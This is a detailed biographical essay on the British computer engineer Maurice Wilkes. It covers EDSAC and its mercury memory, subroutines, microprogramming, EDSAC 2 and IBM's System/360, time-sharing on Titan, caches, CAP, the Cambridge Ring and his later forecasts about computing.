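# Maurice Wilkes (1913–2010): his work in computing and his views on machine intelligence

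## From radio research to EDSAC, 1931–1958

Maurice Vincent Wilkes (1913–2010) was a British computer engineer. He ran the University of Cambridge's computing laboratory for thirty-five years, and his team there built EDSAC, the Electronic Delay Storage Automatic Calculator, one of the first computers that working scientists could use. EDSAC ran its first program on 6 May 1949. Wilkes later invented microprogramming, a way of designing the part of a processor that carries out instructions, and in 1967 he received the Turing Award, the highest honour of the Association for Computing Machinery. From 1951 he also wrote and spoke about whether machines could think.

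Most of the dates below come from the career list in the IEEE Computer Society's *Maurice Vincent Wilkes*, and those after 1989 come from the University of Cambridge's *Maurice V. Wilkes*.

| Years | Post |
|---|---|
| 1931–1934 | Undergraduate, St John's College, Cambridge |
| 1934–1937 | Research student, Cavendish Laboratory, Cambridge |
| 1937–1939 | University demonstrator (a junior teaching post), Mathematical Laboratory, Cambridge |
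| 1939–1945 | War service in radar and operational research |
| 1945–1980 | Head of the Mathematical Laboratory, renamed the Computer Laboratory in 1970; professor of computer technology from 1965 |
| 1980–1986 | Senior consulting engineer, Digital Equipment Corporation, Massachusetts |
| 1986–2002 | Research strategy for Olivetti, whose Cambridge laboratory AT&T bought in 1999 |
| 2002–2010 | Emeritus professor, back at the Computer Laboratory |

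Sources disagree on the year of his doctorate. The IEEE Computer Society gives 1936, the Science Museum Group's *Sir Maurice Wilkes 1913* gives 1938, and 1939 also appears elsewhere. Wilkes said 1937 in a 1992 lecture in Kyoto, published in *A Computer Engineer Looks Back* (Wilkes, 1993). His date is preferable and fits a studentship that began in 1934, though he got the year of a much more important event wrong in the same lecture.

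### Mathematics, radio and radar

At St John's, Wilkes learned mathematical physics (mechanics, electromagnetism and thermodynamics) but little pure mathematics and no set theory. This probably did not hinder him as a builder of computers. In an interview with the historian of computing David Anderson (2009), he complained that mathematicians treated Boolean algebra, the algebra of true and false, as the foundation of computing. He pointed out that it has no time element and that the logic of the early machines was simple anyway.

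Wilkes gained experience in electronics at the Cavendish, where he studied radio waves reflected from the ionosphere, the electrically charged upper layer of the atmosphere. The research required him to design radio equipment for taking measurements, which was then rather new. He already held an amateur transmitting licence and had built a good deal of his own equipment.

He also came to computing in these years. Campbell-Kelly (2011), in *Maurice V. Wilkes 1913-2010*, dates the turning point to a lecture by Douglas Hartree, a Manchester physicist and computing expert. In 1937 a "computer" was a person with a desk calculator. Large calculating machines were analogue, representing a number by a physical quantity such as a distance or the turn of a shaft. Cambridge had a small differential analyser, an analogue machine for solving differential equations, built largely from the construction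 toy Meccano. When the university set up its Mathematical Laboratory that year, Wilkes's first task was to supervise the construction of a full-size analyser. It had not arrived when war broke out.

Six years of radar work added to his knowledge of electronics, and staff jobs taught him how to get things done. He returned in September 1945 to run the laboratory, at first temporarily. It was tiny, but it had the same administrative standing as the Cavendish, so he could start a project without asking anyone. It also had money, with a prewar capital budget of about £10,000. He told Anderson that other groups had to hire an engineer to build their computer. Wilkes was his own group's engineer, and he had also used a desk calculator as a student and knew what users wanted.

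### The stored-program idea

In 1945 Wilkes knew nothing about digital machines. The only large electronic one was ENIAC, which Presper Eckert and John Mauchly had just completed at the Moore School of Electrical Engineering in Philadelphia. It contained over 18,000 vacuum tubes (valves, in British usage). It was fast, but operators had to set up each program with plugs, sockets and switches, and it could hold only twenty numbers. In *Computers Then and Now*, Wilkes (1967) recalled that Eckert and Mauchly saw that the main problem was storage. For their next machine, EDVAC, they proposed one large memory for both instructions and numbers.

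This makes changing jobs quick, because the operator reads in a new program instead of rewiring the machine. The machine can also do arithmetic on its instructions, because they are stored in memory as digits, just as numbers are. EDSAC's order "A 100", for example, meant "add the number in location 100 to the accumulator", the register in which results build up. A programmer could sum the hundred numbers in locations 100 to 199 with a short loop instead of a hundred such orders. On each pass, the machine carried out the order and then added one to the address inside it, so that A 100 became A 101. A conditional order, which jumped or carried on depending on the sign of the accumulator, ended the loop. Wilkes remembered "powerful voices" objecting that to mix instructions and numbers was "going against nature".

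In May 1946 Leslie Comrie, an expert on scientific calculation, came back from the United States with the *First Draft of a Report on the EDVAC*, which the mathematician John von Neumann had written on behalf of the Philadelphia group. Comrie lent it to Wilkes for one night, and Wilkes sat up reading it. From then on, by his own account, he had no real doubt about how computers would develop. In the Kyoto lecture he misdated this event to May 1945, when he was still on war service and von Neumann had not yet written the report. Because the draft carried only von Neumann's name, people came to speak of "von Neumann computers". Wilkes thought this a great injustice to Eckert and Mauchly and preferred the term "stored-program computer".

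Soon afterwards he received a telegram inviting him to a course at the Moore School, which ran from 8 July to 31 August 1946 for 28 students from 20 organisations. Atlantic shipping was still under wartime controls, and more than half the course was over when he arrived. He still learned "all, I repeat all" that anyone then knew about designing such a machine, partly from the lectures and partly from talking to Eckert and Mauchly. He began designing EDSAC on the *Queen Mary* going home, and chose the name as a tribute to EDVAC.

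### How a tube of mercury stores numbers

No one had ever built a digital memory for hundreds of numbers, and without one there was no project. Eckert's suggestion was to store digits as sound. An electrical pulse moves far too fast to keep in any sensible length of wire, whereas sound in mercury travels at 1,450 metres a second, according to The Register (2013). Mercury also matched the acoustic properties of the quartz crystals at either end of the tube. The laboratory's internal report of May 1948, *The EDSAC* (1948), describes the cycle:

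1. Electrical pulses arrive at the tube at intervals of about 2 microseconds. A pulse stands for 1 and a missing pulse for 0.
2. A quartz crystal turns each pulse into a burst of ultrasound, which travels down the mercury.
3. A second crystal at the far end turns the sound back into an electrical pulse, by now weak and misshapen.
4. An amplifier strengthens this pulse, which then opens a gate for a clean pulse from the machine's master clock.
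5. The clean pulse goes back to the first crystal, and the pattern keeps circulating until the machine blocks it and lets a new number in.

The fourth step prevents errors of shape and timing from building up, however many times the pattern goes round, because only fresh clock pulses enter the tube.

How much could one tube hold? A "long" number took 36 pulse places: 34 binary digits, a sign digit and a blank. The designers wanted sixteen long numbers in each tube, so

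16 × 36 = 576 pulses.

The tubes were about 5 feet 4 inches (1.626 metres) long, and sound, travelling through the mercury at 1,450 metres a second, crossed them in 1.121 milliseconds. *nickel and mercury delay lines on edsac*, an article on an engineers' forum that draws on papers written for the management board of the catering firm J. Lyons, gives the rate as 514,000 pulses a second, which works out to 576 pulses in each tube. The rounded figure of one pulse every 2 microseconds gives only about 560, sixteen too few. Temperature could still put the clock and memory out of step, because it changes the speed of sound in mercury. The 1948 plan was to set the clock's pace with another mercury tank at the same temperature, so that clock and memory would drift together.

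Thirty-two tubes stored 512 long numbers of 35 usable digits each, or 17,920 bits, a little over two kilobytes. The second battery of sixteen tubes, which provided half of this capacity, came into operation only in 1952.

EDSAC could read a number only as it emerged from the end of the tube, so reading one at a random moment meant waiting half a circulation on average, about 0.56 milliseconds, and nearly 1.12 at worst. The delay was worse for orders. Each filled 18 pulse places, half the length of a long number, and EDSAC took them from consecutive positions. By the time it had dealt with one order, the next had already gone past, so successive orders were read a full circulation plus one position apart. The University of Cambridge's page of EDSAC figures lists this interval as 33 positions of 18 pulses, or 594 pulses. At the round rate of 500,000 pulses a second, that allows at most 841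 orders a second. The actual average was about 650, and a multiplication took 4.5 milliseconds.

### Whatever would work

Most designers of delay-line computers tried to reduce the time spent waiting for data. They arranged their machines so that a clever programmer could place each instruction and number to emerge from the mercury just when the processor was ready for it. Alan Turing, Wilkes's Cambridge contemporary and by then a computer designer, was one of the pioneers of this technique, known as "optimum coding". The possible gain was large, since on EDSAC's figures one long number took about 0.07 milliseconds to pass, while a whole circulation took more than 1.1 milliseconds.

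Wilkes rejected this approach. He reasoned that engineers would eventually build memories that could reach any word equally quickly, making such ingenuity worthless. He was soon proved right. Jones (2004), in *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines*, notes that magnetic-core memory, which has no such wait, emerged from research within a year or two of 1951. Until then Cambridge accepted a slower machine than it might have had. But its users were coming from desk calculators, and programs that were easy to write were surely worth more to them than a few hundred extra instructions a second.

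Wilkes was just as impatient with the hardware. He told Anderson that once you had something that would work, you did not spend another hour making it simpler or cheaper. Most other designers were aiming for a million pulses a second, but he settled for half that because he wanted to start running real programs. For the memory he went to Thomas Gold, who had worked at a British Admiralty establishment on mercury delay lines, which were used to cancel permanent echoes in radar. Gold's design information saved him many weeks of experiment, and by January 1947 the laboratory knew that an ultrasonic memory would work. Cambridge stayed with mercury, though people discussed cheaper liquids that year. Turing advocated gin, saying it had the right mixture of alcohol and water to keep the speed of sound steady at room temperature.

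Radar experience only partly prepared the team for building a computer. A momentary fault in a radar circuit causes a flash on the screen that probably nobody notices, but in a computer it ruins the calculation. The team therefore had to learn to design circuits that behaved correctly through every momentary change. Wilkes thought this was easy enough once someone had stated the problem properly. The finished EDSAC had some 3,000 valves, about a sixth as many as ENIAC.

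### Subroutines and mistakes

Wilkes set students to work on programming before EDSAC was running. The main figure was David Wheeler, a research student, who put much of his work into the "initial orders", a short program wired permanently into a set of rotary switches. Pressing the start button copied this program into the memory. The program then read the user's paper tape, on which each order was written as a letter and a decimal number, and converted the orders into the binary form the machine used.

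Wilkes (1949) lectured in Amsterdam in September 1949 and reported, in *The EDSAC (Electronic Delay Storage Automatic Calculator)*, a new set of initial orders that made subroutines easier to use. A subroutine is a piece of program, say for finding a square root, that is written once and called by other programs. The programmer who writes it cannot know where in the memory it will end up, so the new initial orders added its starting position to its internal addresses as they read it in. The subroutine must also return to the right place in the main program when it has finished. Wheeler had the main program leave its own position in the accumulator before jumping, and the subroutine used that to write the return address into its own last order. This is the stored-program idea again, with a program altering an instruction as if it were a number.

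Wilkes told BBC listeners that the library held about 150 subroutines by June 1951. Jones points out that the library at Manchester University, home to the other leading British group, was about a third of that size. Wilkes said that calculating a sine each time was generally better than keeping a table of sines in the store, which makes sense because the store had so little room to spare.

That year Wilkes, Wheeler and Stanley Gill, another research student, published *The Preparation of Programs for an Electronic Digital Computer*, the first textbook on programming. According to Herbert (2022), in *Programming the EDSAC*, the aim of this work was to cut the labour of programming enough to make the machine practical for problems that needed only a few hours of computing. If every program took weeks to write, only very large calculations would be worth programming.

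EDSAC's first three programs, which printed tables of squares and of prime numbers, simply worked, and Dr. Dobb's Journal (1999) remarks that no one had expected anything else. Wilkes's next program was full of errors. "Debugging had to be discovered," he said in a 1979 lecture, and he could remember the exact instant he realised that he would spend a large part of his life finding mistakes in his own programs. In the 1951 broadcast he described a typical mistake, forgetting to clear the accumulator before adding up a series of numbers. Careful reading beforehand did not catch every error, so the laboratory wrote routines that printed the contents of the memory after a failure, and a software version of EDSAC that ran a faulty program while printing a trace of what it did.

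### A service for scientists

Wilkes did not try to persuade senior colleagues to use EDSAC. Research students who disliked spending weeks at a desk calculator eagerly used it, even though it was unreliable, and then showed their supervisors the results. By the beginning of 1950 the laboratory was running a regular service. Users hung their tapes on a line, and an operator loaded them in turn.

EDSAC's work was varied from the start. By April 1950 Wheeler had used it to solve a differential equation for the statistician R. A. Fisher. A year later Wilkes listed problems about gaseous stars, the orbits of minor planets, and radio waves in the ionosphere. The best-known user was John Kendrew, who worked out the structure of the protein myoglobin and shared the 1962 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Campbell-Kelly writes that Kendrew's calculations were "largely done on the EDSAC".

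The University of Cambridge's *Celebrating EDSAC* (2026) credits the machine with a part in three Nobel Prizes, the others being Andrew Huxley's in 1963 and the radio astronomer Martin Ryle's in 1974. Its contributions varied in size. According to the university's figures page, EDSAC handled only the early radio astronomy, and its successor, EDSAC 2, did much more. When EDSAC 2 came into operation in 1958, the laboratory shut EDSAC down, dismantled it for lack of space and sold many of the parts for scrap.

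### Was EDSAC the first?

A small machine at Manchester known as the Baby was running in June 1948, eleven months before EDSAC, and kept its program in an electronic memory. The Turing Award citation, reproduced in the Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *Maurice Vincent Wilkes*, calls EDSAC "the first computer with an internally stored program", which is therefore false if taken literally.

Defenders of EDSAC usually retreat to a narrower claim. Campbell-Kelly grants that Manchester "got there first" with an experimental machine and calls EDSAC the first able to run realistic programs. This excludes the Baby, which Tom Kilburn built to prove to the project's sponsors that a new kind of cathode-ray-tube memory would work. But its builders extended the Baby into a prototype of the Manchester Mark 1, which Jones dates to April 1949, a month before EDSAC's first program. People outside the project could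 use the machine while it was still being extended. If "practical" means only that a machine could do useful work, Manchester has the better case here too.

The Kyoto Prize profile instead calls EDSAC the first stored-program computer "to go into service". Cambridge's strongest claim is that EDSAC provided the first computing service, so long as "service" means more than giving other people access to the machine. EDSAC's users had tapes they could read and write in ordinary notation, a large library and soon a textbook, and a scientist with no interest in computers could bring a problem and leave with an answer. Manchester had less of this in 1951, to judge by the size of its library, but it was first to run a stored program and very likely first with a useful machine as well. Wilkes disliked arguments about priority, and told Anderson it had been "a funny race because we were all aiming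 at different finishing points".

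## Microprogramming and shared computers, 1951–1980

EDSAC's memory was large but simple because it consisted of many identical mercury tubes. EDSAC's control unit, the part that turns each instruction into signals for the other circuits, had no such repeating structure. Wilkes became preoccupied with this contrast soon after EDSAC started running. *Maurice Wilkes and the origins of microprogramming* (Dasgupta, 1994) describes his problem as how to design a control unit as regular in structure as a memory.

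Wilkes had practical reasons for proposing microprogramming. He and John Stringer, a colleague at the Mathematical Laboratory, pointed out in *Microprogramming and the Design of the Control Circuits* (1953) that regular equipment is the easiest to maintain, because an engineer looking for a fault can keep its structure in mind. Control was usually the most complicated part of a computer, and each new kind of instruction generally needed special circuits. Designers had therefore left out instructions that users would have liked, such as those for floating-point arithmetic, in which the machine keeps track of where the point goes in a number.

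### A program inside the control unit

Wilkes found part of the answer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where he visited a computer called Whirlwind. According to a history of microprogramming by Mark Smotherman of Clemson University, last updated in 2024, Wilkes saw a grid of diodes there that generated the control signals. A diode lets current through in only one direction. An engineer could place one where two wires of the grid crossed, so that a pulse on the first wire reached whatever circuit the second wire led to.

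Whirlwind's grid could produce only a fixed run of eight pulses for each instruction. Back in Cambridge, Wilkes realised that he could add a second grid to choose the next step, and let the choice depend on the data. The control unit would then be a tiny computer with a program of its own. He called the technique microprogramming and presented it in July 1951, at the conference that inaugurated Manchester's new computer. The fuller design that Wilkes and Stringer published two years later works as follows:

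1. A register holds the number of one row in the stored table. When a pulse arrives, a decoding circuit steers it down that row.
2. The row crosses the first grid, where diodes pass the pulse on to particular gates. The open gates let a number move between registers, or through the adder.
3. The row also crosses the second grid, where the diodes spell out the number of the next row. This number goes into a second register.
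4. Just before the next pulse, the number moves from the second register to the first, and the cycle repeats.

To begin an instruction, the machine puts the instruction's code into the second register and fills the remaining places with zeros, so the code is the number of the row where that instruction's steps begin.

A conditional step has two next-row numbers in the second grid. A flip-flop, a circuit that holds one binary digit, selects which one is used. An earlier step can set the flip-flop from any digit in any register, so the machine can branch on whether a number is negative. It can also repeat steps in a loop. Multiplication, for example, becomes a loop of additions and shifts that tests one digit of the multiplier on each pass.

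### An "add" instruction, row by row

Smotherman illustrates the method with an imaginary computer with four instructions and a table of sixteen rows. If its accumulator contains 7, location 100 contains 5, and the next instruction is "add 100", the machine goes through eight rows.

| Row | What the signals do | Next row |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Send the address of the next instruction to the memory | 2 |
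| 2 | Read the memory; add one to the instruction counter | 3 |
| 3 | Copy the instruction, "add 100", into the instruction register | 4 |
| 4 | None; the instruction's code selects the next row | 8 |
| 8 | Send the address 100 to the memory | 9 |
| 9 | Read the memory, which delivers 5 | 10 |
| 10 | Send 7 from the accumulator to the adder and add | 11 |
| 11 | Copy the sum, 12, into the accumulator | 0 |

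The first four rows fetch the instruction and are the same for every instruction. At row 4 this machine looks up the starting row in a small separate table, whereas Wilkes and Stringer would have used the code directly. The instruction "jump if the accumulator is zero" starts at row 15, which normally leads back to row 0. If the accumulator contains zero, a signal changes the last digit of the next-row number from 0 to 1, and row 1 puts the jump address into the instruction counter.

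If the arithmetic circuits can already subtract, a new "subtract" instruction needs the same four steps as "add". With wired control, every signal has its own logic circuit. The signal that loads the accumulator, for instance, must fire at step 6 of a "load" instruction or step 7 of an "add". To add "subtract", the designer has to extend six such circuits, connect the signal for subtraction, and check that the old instructions still work, whereas with microprogramming the designer writes four new rows.

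Adding instructions is easy only if there is room, and Smotherman's machine has already used all its rows and instruction codes. Wilkes and Stringer advised designers to leave space for as many steps as they were likely to need. They also suggested interchangeable grids, so that users could choose the instruction set that suited their work.

The main drawback of microprogramming is speed. Wired circuits produce a signal as soon as their gates settle, whereas a microprogrammed machine must read a row of the table for every step. EDSAC's mercury memory would have been far too slow for this. With an average wait of 0.56 milliseconds per row, the eight rows above would have taken about 4.5 milliseconds, roughly three times as long as EDSAC needed for an average order. The table also takes up a lot of memory, because in its simplest form every row has a place for every signal in the machine, and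 most of those places are empty. Smotherman attributes the slow adoption of microprogramming in the 1950s to the difficulty of making fast control memories.

### EDSAC 2

A diode grid for a full instruction set would have been too large, so the Cambridge team used ferrite rings called magnetic cores. They tested a small version with 64 steps in 1957. EDSAC 2, which began operating in 1958, had 1,024 cores in a 32-by-32 square.

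Peter Titman, an engineer with the Lyons computer team, inspected the machine that June. Titman (1958) explained in *Visit to Cambridge, 9th June 1958* that each core had wires threaded through it. When the machine switched a core, pulses in these wires opened the gates for one step and selected the core for the next. A conditional step had more than one core, and a flip-flop determined which one switched.

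In a 1992 paper, quoted in the forum thread *EDSAC 2, a microprogrammed bit slice machine from 1958*, Wilkes described a problem with the cores. Selecting one slightly disturbed the others in its row and column, and a wire that passed through many of these could pick up enough stray voltage to open a gate by mistake. The team therefore allowed each wire to pass through at most four cores in any row or column, and wrote a program for the old EDSAC to find an arrangement that obeyed the rule. Wilkes thought this must have been one of the first nontrivial uses of a computer to help design another.

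EDSAC 2 had the floating-point instructions that designers had been afraid to include. Wheeler's copy of its microprogram came back to the University of Cambridge Computer Laboratory in 2026, and the laboratory's *DJW26 EDSAC-2 Portfolio* reports a first study of it. The microprogram has 847 steps. In a simulation of a 14,580-instruction program, the average instruction took about 13 steps. EDSAC 2 could add two 41-digit binary numbers in one step, whereas the first EDSAC had to add numbers digit by digit.

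The machine also showed that Wilkes and Stringer had been too optimistic about changing the instruction set later. They had seen "no difficulty" in doing so if experience revealed a need. Titman thought it would be easy enough to give another machine a different set, but "a formidable task" to rewire one already in use. He also noted that a single control matrix could do only one thing at a time, so EDSAC 2 could not read or print anything during a long floating-point addition.

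Microprogramming was Wilkes's idea, but EDSAC 2 was the work of several people. Stringer helped develop the scheme and gave a talk at Cambridge on the machine's logical design, which Pinkerton wrote up for Lyons in *Logical Design of EDSAC II with special reference to Micro-programming* (1952). William Renwick designed the core memory, and Wheeler wrote the microprogram. With Wilkes, they wrote the main paper on the control unit, *The design of the control unit of an electronic digital computer* (Wilkes, Renwick and Wheeler, 1958).

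### IBM's System/360

In 1964 IBM announced System/360, a family of computers at very different prices that could all run the same programs. Microprogramming made the cheap models possible. The Model 30 could handle only 8 bits at a time, though the instruction set called for 32-bit arithmetic, so its microprogram added long numbers in pieces. Weber (1967), in *Microprogramming the IBM System/360 Model 30*, describes a step that adds two 8-bit pieces and the carry from the previous pair, then saves the new carry for the next pair.

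Smotherman gives these figures for the four microprogrammed models in the original range:

| | Model 30 | Model 40 | Model 50 | Model 65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum rent per month | $4,000 | $7,000 | $15,000 | $35,000 |
| Width of data path (bits) | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
| Scientific speed (thousand operations a second) | 7.94 | 33.4 | 187 | 1,390 |
| Control memory cycle (nanoseconds) | 750 | 625 | 500 | 200 |
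| Main memory cycle (nanoseconds) | 1,500 | 2,500 | 2,000 | 750 |

In every microprogrammed model, the control memory was two to four times as fast as the main memory. IBM had developed three kinds of read-only memory to achieve this. The two high-end models, the 75 and the 91, had wired control instead, which suggests that the loss of speed from microprogramming still mattered.

The Model 30 finally made the microprogram easy to change. It was stored on plastic cards the size of ordinary punched cards, with copper tabs inside, and an engineer could punch and swap in new ones at the customer's site. IBM's customers also had many programs for older machines such as the IBM 1401, and studies suggested that simulating those machines in software would make the programs run two to ten times slower. The Model 30's engineers proposed an extra control memory, much like Wilkes and Stringer's interchangeable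 grids, that would let the new computer carry out 1401 instructions directly. IBM combined this with software simulation, and it worked so well that many customers never converted their old programs.

IBM probably got the principle of microprogramming from Cambridge, and much of its confidence in it from its own engineers. In the 1992 paper Wilkes wrote that W. S. Elliott, the head of IBM's laboratory at Hursley in England, drew the company's attention to EDSAC 2, and that IBM adopted microprogramming as a result. Cuthbert Hurd, an IBM vice president, visited Cambridge on 2 October 1961 without explaining why, and later told Wilkes that the visit had been an important factor in the decision. Smotherman gives more weight to John Fairclough, who had been building a small microprogrammed computer at Hursley since the late 1950s. The two accounts are compatible, since Fairclough was working on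 Wilkes's idea.

### Simpler processors

By the late 1960s most computers, except the very fastest and the very simplest, were microprogrammed, and they remained so for about two decades. Microprogramming had made elaborate instructions easy to add, and designers added many. *Simulating the IBM 360/50 mainframe from its microcode* (2022) gives the example of System/360's "edit" instruction, which could turn the digits 1234567 into "$***12,345.67" for printing on a cheque.

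Two developments in the 1980s weakened the case for microprogramming. Processors acquired caches, small fast memories for what the program was currently using, so fetching several simple instructions no longer took much longer than reading several rows of a control memory. Design software also made wired control easy to change, because an engineer could edit a description of the circuit and have the computer work out the gates. Designers of reduced instruction set computers (RISC) therefore chose simple instructions and wired control. One can see RISC as compiling programs directly into microcode, though some of its proponents traced it instead to Seymour Cray's supercomputers of the 1960s.

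Microprogramming survives in a smaller role. In Intel-compatible processors, wired decoders handle simple instructions and an on-chip control memory supplies the steps for the most complex ones. Most of these chips also have a small rewritable memory for corrections, so a manufacturer can fix some faults in processors it has already sold. Wilkes and Stringer claimed in 1953 that microprogramming made alterations easy, and this advantage has outlasted most of the others.

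### Titan and time-sharing

Around 1960 the laboratory began planning a successor to EDSAC 2. It could not afford Atlas, the large computer that Manchester University and the firm Ferranti were building, so it joined Ferranti in designing a cheaper version, called Titan. Work on the operating system was well under way when Wilkes learned of MIT's Compatible Time-Sharing System, before his colleagues did. A time-sharing computer switches rapidly between jobs so that many people can use it at once, typing at their own terminals instead of queuing with paper tape.

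Wilkes's contribution was to see that Cambridge should do the same, and to get the equipment. According to the IEEE Computer Society, he persuaded the manufacturer to supply a disk for users' files, at first without charge. His colleagues designed much of what made Titan distinctive. In A. G. Fraser's filing system, permission to use a file could depend on the program being used as well as on the person using it. For example, a file of accounts could be accessible only through the accounting program.

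Roger Needham found a safer way to store passwords on Titan. The system put each password through a one-way function, a calculation that is easy to do but impractical to reverse, and stored only the result. When a user typed a password, Titan repeated the calculation and compared the results. Someone who stole the file could not simply read the passwords from it. Titan was the first system to protect its password file this way, and the method is now almost universal.

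### "Slave memories"

Time-sharing also led Wilkes to caches. Each time the computer switched users, it had to bring another program into its fast memory, and copying the whole program was wasteful if only a small part would run before the next switch. In *Slave Memories and Dynamic Storage Allocation*, Wilkes (1965) proposed a fast "slave memory" that would collect words automatically as the program used them.

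He first described a small one for instructions, with 32 places. A word from location 10,259 of the main memory goes into place 19, because

10,259 = 320 × 32 + 19,

and the slave stores the number 320 beside it as a tag. When the processor next asks for location 10,259, the hardware looks in place 19 and checks the tag. If it is 320, the slave has the right word. Otherwise the word comes from the main memory, and a copy replaces whatever was in place 19.

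Wilkes then extended the principle to a slave of about 32,000 words, backed by a main memory of a million. In the simplest version, each word in the slave has two tag bits. One shows whether the program has already called for the word, and the other shows whether the program has changed it. When the computer switches to another program, it copies only the changed words back to the main memory.

The slave in his example takes 1 microsecond to read and the main memory takes 8. If the hardware always tries the slave first and finds a fraction *h* of the words there, the average time in microseconds is

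1 + 8 × (1 − *h*).

If the fast memory serves 90 per cent of accesses, the average access time is 1.8 microseconds. At 50 per cent, it is 5 microseconds. Wilkes claimed that in practical cases the average would be nearer to the fast memory's access time than to the slow one's. This requires an average below 4.5 microseconds, so the fast memory must serve a little over 56 per cent of accesses.

Wilkes gave no measurements, but IBM soon had some. In *Structural aspects of the System/360 Model 85*, Liptay (1968) tested a cache for that machine on 19 recorded stretches of real programs, each about 250,000 instructions long. The processor found what it needed in the cache 96.8 per cent of the time. At that rate, Wilkes's system would have averaged about 1.26 microseconds. It would probably have done somewhat worse, because it fetched single words, while IBM's cache fetched 64 bytes at a time and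 so often had the neighbouring words ready, but his claim left plenty of margin for this.

History of Information's *Maurice Wilkes Introduces Memory Caching* credits him with introducing the cache, but in his own paper Wilkes thanked G. Scarrott for first suggesting the idea to his Cambridge colleagues, and Wheeler and Neil Wiseman for designing the slave memory of the Atlas 2 computer. He also cited a Japanese design from 1962. Wilkes extended the idea from a few dozen instructions to a large memory for whole programs and their data, and added a workable way of sharing it among users. It is unclear whether IBM took anything from him, as Liptay cited only one earlier paper, which was not his.

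### CAP and the Cambridge Ring

In 1970 Wilkes and Needham set out to build CAP, a computer that would control access to memory more strictly. A program could reach a piece of memory only if it held a "capability", a token that identified the piece and what the holder could do with it. A sorting routine, for example, might receive a capability only for the list it had to sort, so that a mistake in the routine could not damage other data. Because checking every access in full would have been slow, CAP kept recently used capabilities in a cache, and a microprogram worked out any that were not there.

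The team wrote the operating system almost entirely in a version of the programming language Algol 68, and the work went unusually smoothly. It was hard to tell how much the capability hardware had contributed, because the language caught many errors before a program ran.

The Cambridge Ring began with a visit to the Swiss firm Hasler in 1974, where Wilkes saw a ring-shaped digital network for telephony. He realised at once that such a ring could connect computers, and he started a project when he got home. The laboratory changed the design considerably. In its version, fixed-size slots travelled round the ring, and a machine sent data by waiting for an empty slot and filling it. The designers believed this would be easier to maintain than Hasler's scheme, in which each machine inserted its message into the stream. The Ring carried 10 million bits a second.

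The Cambridge Ring was at first meant only to save money by letting several small computers share a printer. It could also spread a computing job over many machines. Several companies sold Ring equipment, and the Science and Engineering Research Council bought some for British universities, which for a time had more practical experience of distributed computing than anyone else. In Cambridge, researchers built a system that lent users a processor from a common pool when they needed more power. Needham and Andrew Herbert published the book on that system in 1982, two years after Wilkes had retired from the laboratory.

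## Industry posts and late judgements on computing, 1980–2010

In 1980 Wilkes reached Cambridge's retirement age of 67 and went to Massachusetts to work for Digital Equipment Corporation, a leading maker of minicomputers. According to the university's *CV for Maurice V. Wilkes*, he was also an adjunct professor at MIT from 1981 to 1985. Neither the CV nor Campbell-Kelly credits him with a particular Digital machine. He published his autobiography, *Memoirs of a Computer Pioneer*, in 1985.

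When Wilkes worked at Digital, the company's main product was about to lose its lead. In 1986, the year he left, MIPS Computer Systems demonstrated a single-chip processor, the R2000. Wilkes wrote in *The CMOS End-Point and Related Topics in Computing* that it was about five times as fast as Digital's popular VAX 780. The R2000 used CMOS, a way of making chips that most of the industry had thought suitable only for home computers.

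Wilkes returned to England in the spring of 1986, just in time, he wrote on his web page, to become a founding member of the laboratory that the Italian firm Olivetti was opening in Cambridge. He advised on research strategy there for sixteen years. One early project, which Olivetti ran jointly with the university, was Pandora, a workstation that showed live video of a colleague in another office. Wilkes explained in *A Perspective on Computer Progress in the Last Five Years*, written around 1990, that the aim was to learn, without waiting for faster networks, how people would use such a system. AT&T, which by then owned the laboratory, closed it in 2002, and Wilkes, aged 88, moved back to the university.

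### Honours and Babbage

Wilkes won the Kyoto Prize, a Japanese award for science, technology and the arts, in 1992. Campbell-Kelly wrongly calls him its first recipient. The prize's own list has 21 people and the Nobel Foundation as laureates before 1992. Wilkes was not the first in his own category either, since John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence, won the prize for information science in 1988. Wilkes is very unlikely to have caused the mistake, because his acceptance lecture mentioned an engineer who had won in 1989.

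In 1997 Wilkes received the von Neumann Medal, though he thought von Neumann had received too much credit for the stored-program computer. That year he also shared the Mountbatten Medal with Tom Kilburn, who had built the Manchester Baby. Wilkes was knighted in 2000.

He also studied Charles Babbage, the Victorian designer of mechanical computers, prompted by the centenary of Babbage's death. According to Campbell-Kelly, he was the first modern scholar to work through Babbage's manuscripts in the Science Museum Library. In 2004 he told Hally, in *Maurice Wilkes Interview*, that the difference engine, for calculating tables, was "a dud idea", but that the notebooks on the programmable analytical engine were "verging on genius". Babbage never published the notebooks, and Wilkes told Anderson that he had known nothing about Babbage when he designed EDSAC.

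### Forecasts from the 1960s

At Kyoto Wilkes advised young people to listen carefully to their elders, but not to defer to remarks that no longer fitted the world they lived in. He had some practice in applying this to himself. In 1996 he wrote a sequel to his 1967 Turing lecture, *Computers Then and Now—Part 2*, and began with a mistake. In 1964 he had predicted an international computer network by 1984, which was about right, and a severe shortage of long-distance telephone capacity, which was not. He had imagined callers paying extra to have the emotion in their voices transmitted. Optical fibre made capacity plentiful, and by 1984 nobody was talking about compressing telephone calls. (Mobile phones soon revived the idea, because radio capacity remained scarce.)

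In his 1967 lecture, Wilkes defended time-sharing, which was then behind schedule and attracting critics. He compared the dispute with an earlier one over high-level programming languages. Opponents of those languages had correctly said that the resulting programs ran more slowly and needed more memory, but people used the languages anyway because they saved so much work. He expected time-sharing to win in the same way.

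Personal computers did win for a while. Around 1990 Wilkes described how users had tired of overloaded central machines and bought personal computers, then connected them to a network to get central filing, printing and mail back. By 1996 he was proposing to move the computers away from users' desks again. His Olivetti colleagues had designed a fibre link fast enough to connect a workstation to a distant display, so all the processors could sit in one equipment room while each user kept only a screen and a keyboard. The laboratory's VNC software, released in 1998, achieved much the same over an ordinary network. Cloud computing has since put much of the world's processing into shared central machines, which is closer to what he expected in 1967 than the way offices worked in 1996.

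Wilkes predicted that people would look back on 1967 as a time when designers were only beginning to understand the principles of programming languages, and he thought it too early to standardise on one or two. In 1996 he saw no reason to change this view, but he had to abandon a more specific one. In 1967 a programmer who chose a language also had to accept its data structures. FORTRAN had arrays, which suited arithmetic, and LISP had lists, which suited the manipulation of symbols. Wilkes suspected that no language could do both jobs well and suggested giving up the search for one. He was right that fixed data structures were the obstacle, but he underestimated how easily designers would remove it. By 1996 the major languages did both jobs, because they let programmers define their own structures.

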